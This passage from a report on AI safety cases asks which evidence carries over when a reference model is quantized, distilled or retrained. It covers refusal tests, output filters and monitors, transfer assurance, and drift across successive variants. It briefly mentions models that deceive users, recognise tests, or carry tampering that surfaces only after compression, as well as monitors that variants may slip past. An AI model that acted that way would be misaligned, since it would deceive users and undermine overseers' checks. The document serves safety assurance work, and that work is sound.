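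Late corrections are again an exception. Suppose the developer found that the reference model sometimes deceived users and trained this out with small changes to the weights. Rounding the weights might undo the correction, as it undid unlearning. The unlearning experiments didn't test this, but the possibility is serious enough that the developer should repeat the tests that first revealed the deception.

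More of this claim needs new evidence after distillation, quantization-aware training or retraining after pruning, because these methods add training that the reference never had. The behavioural tests are also harder to interpret on a weaker model, because a variant that fails to carry out a harmful plan may lack the skill. Tests like PropensityBench, where the safe and harmful choices are equally easy, are therefore more informative.

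### Filters and monitors

An outside filter's catch rate depends on the model whose answers it checks as well as on the filter, so the rate can change even if the developer leaves the filter unchanged. Developers usually tune a filter on the reference's harmful answers. A compressed copy may word its answers differently, stop partway through or mix languages. It may also answer kinds of request that the reference always refused, so nobody has tested the filter on those answers.

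Here is an invented example in which both models answer the same share of harmful requests:

| | Reference model | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful answers | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Answers the filter catches | 1,900 (95%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Answers that reach users | 100 | 400 |

The two models refuse equally often, but four times as many harmful answers from the variant reach users. To measure the catch rate, the developer needs harmful answers that the variant itself wrote. Ordinary tests produce few of these, so testers may have to use jailbreaks to get them.

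The amount of rechecking depends on what the filter reads:

| What the filter or monitor reads | What to do for a variant |
|---|---|
| Users' messages | Keep it if the variant receives similar requests |
| The model's answers | Measure the catch rate again and perhaps change the threshold |
| The model's written reasoning | Check that the variant still writes down the steps the monitor looks for |
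| Internal activations | Test it on the variant and refit it if necessary |

Human reviewers can also become overloaded. If a filter refers 1% of conversations to them, 100,000 conversations a day produce 1,000 cases. If a cheaper variant handles a million conversations a day, the same filter would refer 10,000. Even with the same catch rate, the filter would be much less useful if nobody had time to read those cases.

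### Which parts of the argument a change reopens

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case of a component such as a car's pedestrian detector. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to deploying it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every later update. They must also record the case's assumptions, such as that a detector will operate only in daylight, and monitor whether these still hold.

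Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the AMLAS method with a road-sign detector whose weights have to be quantized to run on a car's small computer. They rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware instead of relying on the original detector's results. They note that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning, not large language models. It is harder to say when a rerun is complete for a language model, because it can receive almost any request, whereas a sign detector has one task with measurable errors.

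Repeating all six stages after each change would be expensive. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose keeping some parts of a safety case fixed and reassessing only the others. Their process, transfer assurance, works as follows:

1. The developer builds the original case and sets up monitors for changes that would invalidate it. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, a monitor watches for children's voices.
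2. When a monitor raises an alert or the developer wants to change the model, experts decide which parts of the case the change affects and record their reasons in a change impact report. They may decide to restrict how people use the system instead of retraining the model.
3. If the model does need retraining, the developer retrains it, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS and updates the monitors.

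The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a network's layers and retrain the rest. Evidence about the frozen layers might then remain valid. Quantization doesn't fit this pattern well, because it slightly changes nearly every weight and leaves no part of the network frozen. The parts of the case that can stay fixed are those about something other than the weights. The table applies the six AMLAS stages to two kinds of variant, assuming that the intended use hasn't changed:

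| Part of the case | 4-bit copy, no further training | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Role and setting | Stays | Stays |
| Safety requirements | Stay | Stay |
| Data | Stays, with any calibration text added | Reopens |
| Training | Stays, with the rounding method added | Reopens |
| Verification | Reopens | Reopens |
| Deployment | Reopens | Reopens |

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that are retrained in stages. Transfer assurance therefore helps organise the decision but doesn't establish how much retesting is enough.

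In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes automating some of this work. Software links each piece of evidence to a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the exact file that the evidence describes. When a file changes, the software rechecks only the evidence that depends on it. A quantized copy has a different hash from its reference, so nobody could accidentally present the reference's refusal results as the copy's.

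Zhao also wants software to calculate some new results from old ones. In an illustrative case study, a chatbot's collection of 8,000 documents is 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The weighted average for the combined collection is 92%. No comparable formula is known for how rounding a model's weights changes its refusals, so the developer has to measure the change.

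Reusing old evidence can encourage people to copy a safety case without thinking. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, a danger that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan highlighted. A change impact report helps only if the people writing it are willing to conclude that the old case no longer holds.

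### More use, cheaper attacks and unmonitored devices

Habli and colleagues separate the argument about a general-purpose model from the argument about the system that uses it, and require both. A comparison of two models contributes mainly to the model argument. A lower price can invalidate the system argument even if the variant behaves exactly like its reference.

The simplest reason is that people may use a cheaper model more. If two models each fail on 0.1% of harmful requests, the number of failures depends entirely on use:

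| | Harmful requests a month | Failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Cheaper variant | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

To keep the total at 100, the variant would have to fail a tenth as often as the reference. Some of the extra failures might have happened anyway. If 600,000 of the million requests would otherwise have gone to other models with the same failure rate, the variant adds 400 failures, not 1,000. The variant's benefits also grow with use, so a developer can reasonably accept more failures when each does little harm. That argument is much weaker for help with weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

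A cheaper variant also lets attackers make more attempts on the same budget. A safety case that relies on attackers running out of money may no longer hold, but a limit on attempts per account would still work.

The safety case changes most when a variant runs on users' own devices, because the developer can no longer see failures, update a filter on every copy or withdraw the model. Transfer assurance depends on monitors that show when the case has stopped being valid, and the developer may have none for these copies. A case that relies on the developer's filters and monitoring therefore can't carry over to a downloadable copy. The copy's safety case would need to rest on a lack of dangerous capability, or on refusals that hold up when the device's owner tries to remove them.

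### Drift across a series of variants

If a developer compares each new variant only with the one before it, failure rates can drift upwards, just as the biology scores could under the EU's rule. If the reference model fails on 4% of harmful requests and each comparison allows that rate to rise by 2 percentage points, the fifth variant could fail on 14% even though every variant passed its test.

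A variant that is worse by the full 2-point margin has only a 5% chance of passing, so a loss of 2 points at every step is unlikely. But with 2,474 paired prompts and 4% churn, a variant that is 1 point worse has about an 80% chance of passing. Five variants in a row, each 1 point worse than the one before, would all pass about a third of the time, and the failure rate would then have risen from 4% to 9%. If the developer compared each variant with the original reference instead, the second would be 2 points worse and have only a 5% chance of passing.

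Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents and valves, because researchers may test each new generation only against the one before.

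Careless testing makes the drift worse. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. A similar error would become more likely if the service being tested sent some of the variant's requests to the reference model without the testers' knowledge.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated biocreep in software that makes diagnoses. It measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 points for each. Every update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. When each update was tested only against the last approved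 version, both measures ended well below where they started.

In another simulation, the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Testing only against the original version worked about as badly there as approving every update, because the original was so much weaker than the later versions. Testing each update against all the previously approved versions controlled the drift in the first simulation and made performance much steadier in the second.

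A developer who wants to use the original reference model's safety case needs to compare each new variant with that model. Showing that a treatment is non-inferior is useful only when there is strong evidence for the standard treatment (*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*), and an intermediate variant usually has much less evidence behind it than the original model. Comparing the new variant with the latest one as well would protect improvements made since the original, such as a repaired jailbreak. The developer should keep the original weights and serving software, because later comparisons will need the original model's answers to new prompts.

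### A worked case for a 4-bit variant

Suppose a developer runs a 16-bit reference model on its own servers and wants to add a 4-bit copy at a lower price. All the figures are invented. The reference model receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and answers 4% of them. The filter misses 5% of those answers, so 200 reach users. The safety case allows up to 500 such answers to reach users each month across the whole service.

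The developer made the copy itself. This matters because someone can tamper with a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression. Applying the reference model's safety case to the copy therefore depends on trusting the source of the model.

In the reference model's safety case, the developer argues that the model can't help with biological weapons because the relevant material was kept out of its training data, and that it can't give advanced hacking help because of unlearning. On a hacking test, the model scored 60% before unlearning and 30% afterwards. The first 4-bit copy scores 52%, so the hacking claim doesn't carry over to it. The developer repeats the unlearning with larger changes to the weights and quantizes the model again. The new copy scores 31%, which is within the margin declared for that test. Because this copy has had training that the reference didn't, the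 developer runs all the other tests on it and discards the first copy's results.

| Claim | Evidence from the repaired copy | Remaining gap | What would end inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't help with biological weapons | No higher than the reference on biology tests; same filtered data | The tests may miss practical skills | The excluded material turns up in the training data |
| It can't give advanced hacking help | 31% on the hacking test, against 30% for the reference | Other methods might recover the knowledge | A different quantization method, or an attack that recovers the knowledge |
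| It refuses harmful requests | At most 1.3 points worse on 2,000 paired prompts; an equally thorough search found no new weakness | Rare failures and kinds of request that nobody tested | A jailbreak that works much better on the copy, or a new chat template |
| It has no harmful aims | Same results on behavioural tests, including those for late corrections | It may recognise the tests | Further training, or an incident that the tests didn't predict |
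| The filter catches what remains | It missed 12 of 400 harmful answers that the copy wrote | Attackers may learn to disguise answers | Too many harmful requests, or copies that run outside the developer's servers |

The developer hasn't tested the copy on long agent tasks, so it releases the copy for chat only. Picardi and colleagues suggest this kind of restriction as an alternative to changing the model. If the developer turned on tools later, it would have to re-examine the claims about refusals and aims.

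The developer can calculate how many harmful requests the copy can receive before the two models together exceed the limit of 500 harmful answers a month. On the 2,000 paired prompts, 50 answers changed from safe to unsafe and 40 from unsafe to safe, a worsening of 0.5 points with an upper bound of 1.3 points. Adding that upper bound to the reference's 4% means the copy may answer up to 5.3% of harmful requests. The miss rate for those answers is 3% (12 of 400), with an upper bound of about 5%. Multiplying the two upper bounds shows that up to 0.265% of harmful requests may get a harmful answer that is missed. The reference already accounts for 200 of the 500 allowed, so the copy can add 300, which it would reach at about 113,000 harmful requests a month. That is only slightly more than the reference receives.

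Either bound could be wrong, and real requests may differ from the test prompts, so a sensible developer would set the alert below 113,000. Even if the copy had passed every comparison, the existing case would no longer cover it if the low price attracted ten times the reference's traffic. The developer would then need a better filter, stronger refusals or a limit on use.

A flaw in the reference model can also prevent its safety case from carrying over to the variant. If someone finds that the reference helps with a type of attack that its evaluators never tested, the variant probably does too, and the developer has to reopen both safety cases.

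Much less of the safety case would carry over to a distilled student. If the developer had pretrained the student separately, it might contain the hacking knowledge that the developer had removed from the teacher, and its training data might include the biology material that was absent from the teacher's. Its refusals and aims would depend on its training as well as the teacher's outputs. The developer could reuse the list of harms, the test prompts, the limit of 500 harmful answers and perhaps a filter on users' messages, but would have to assess the student as a new model.
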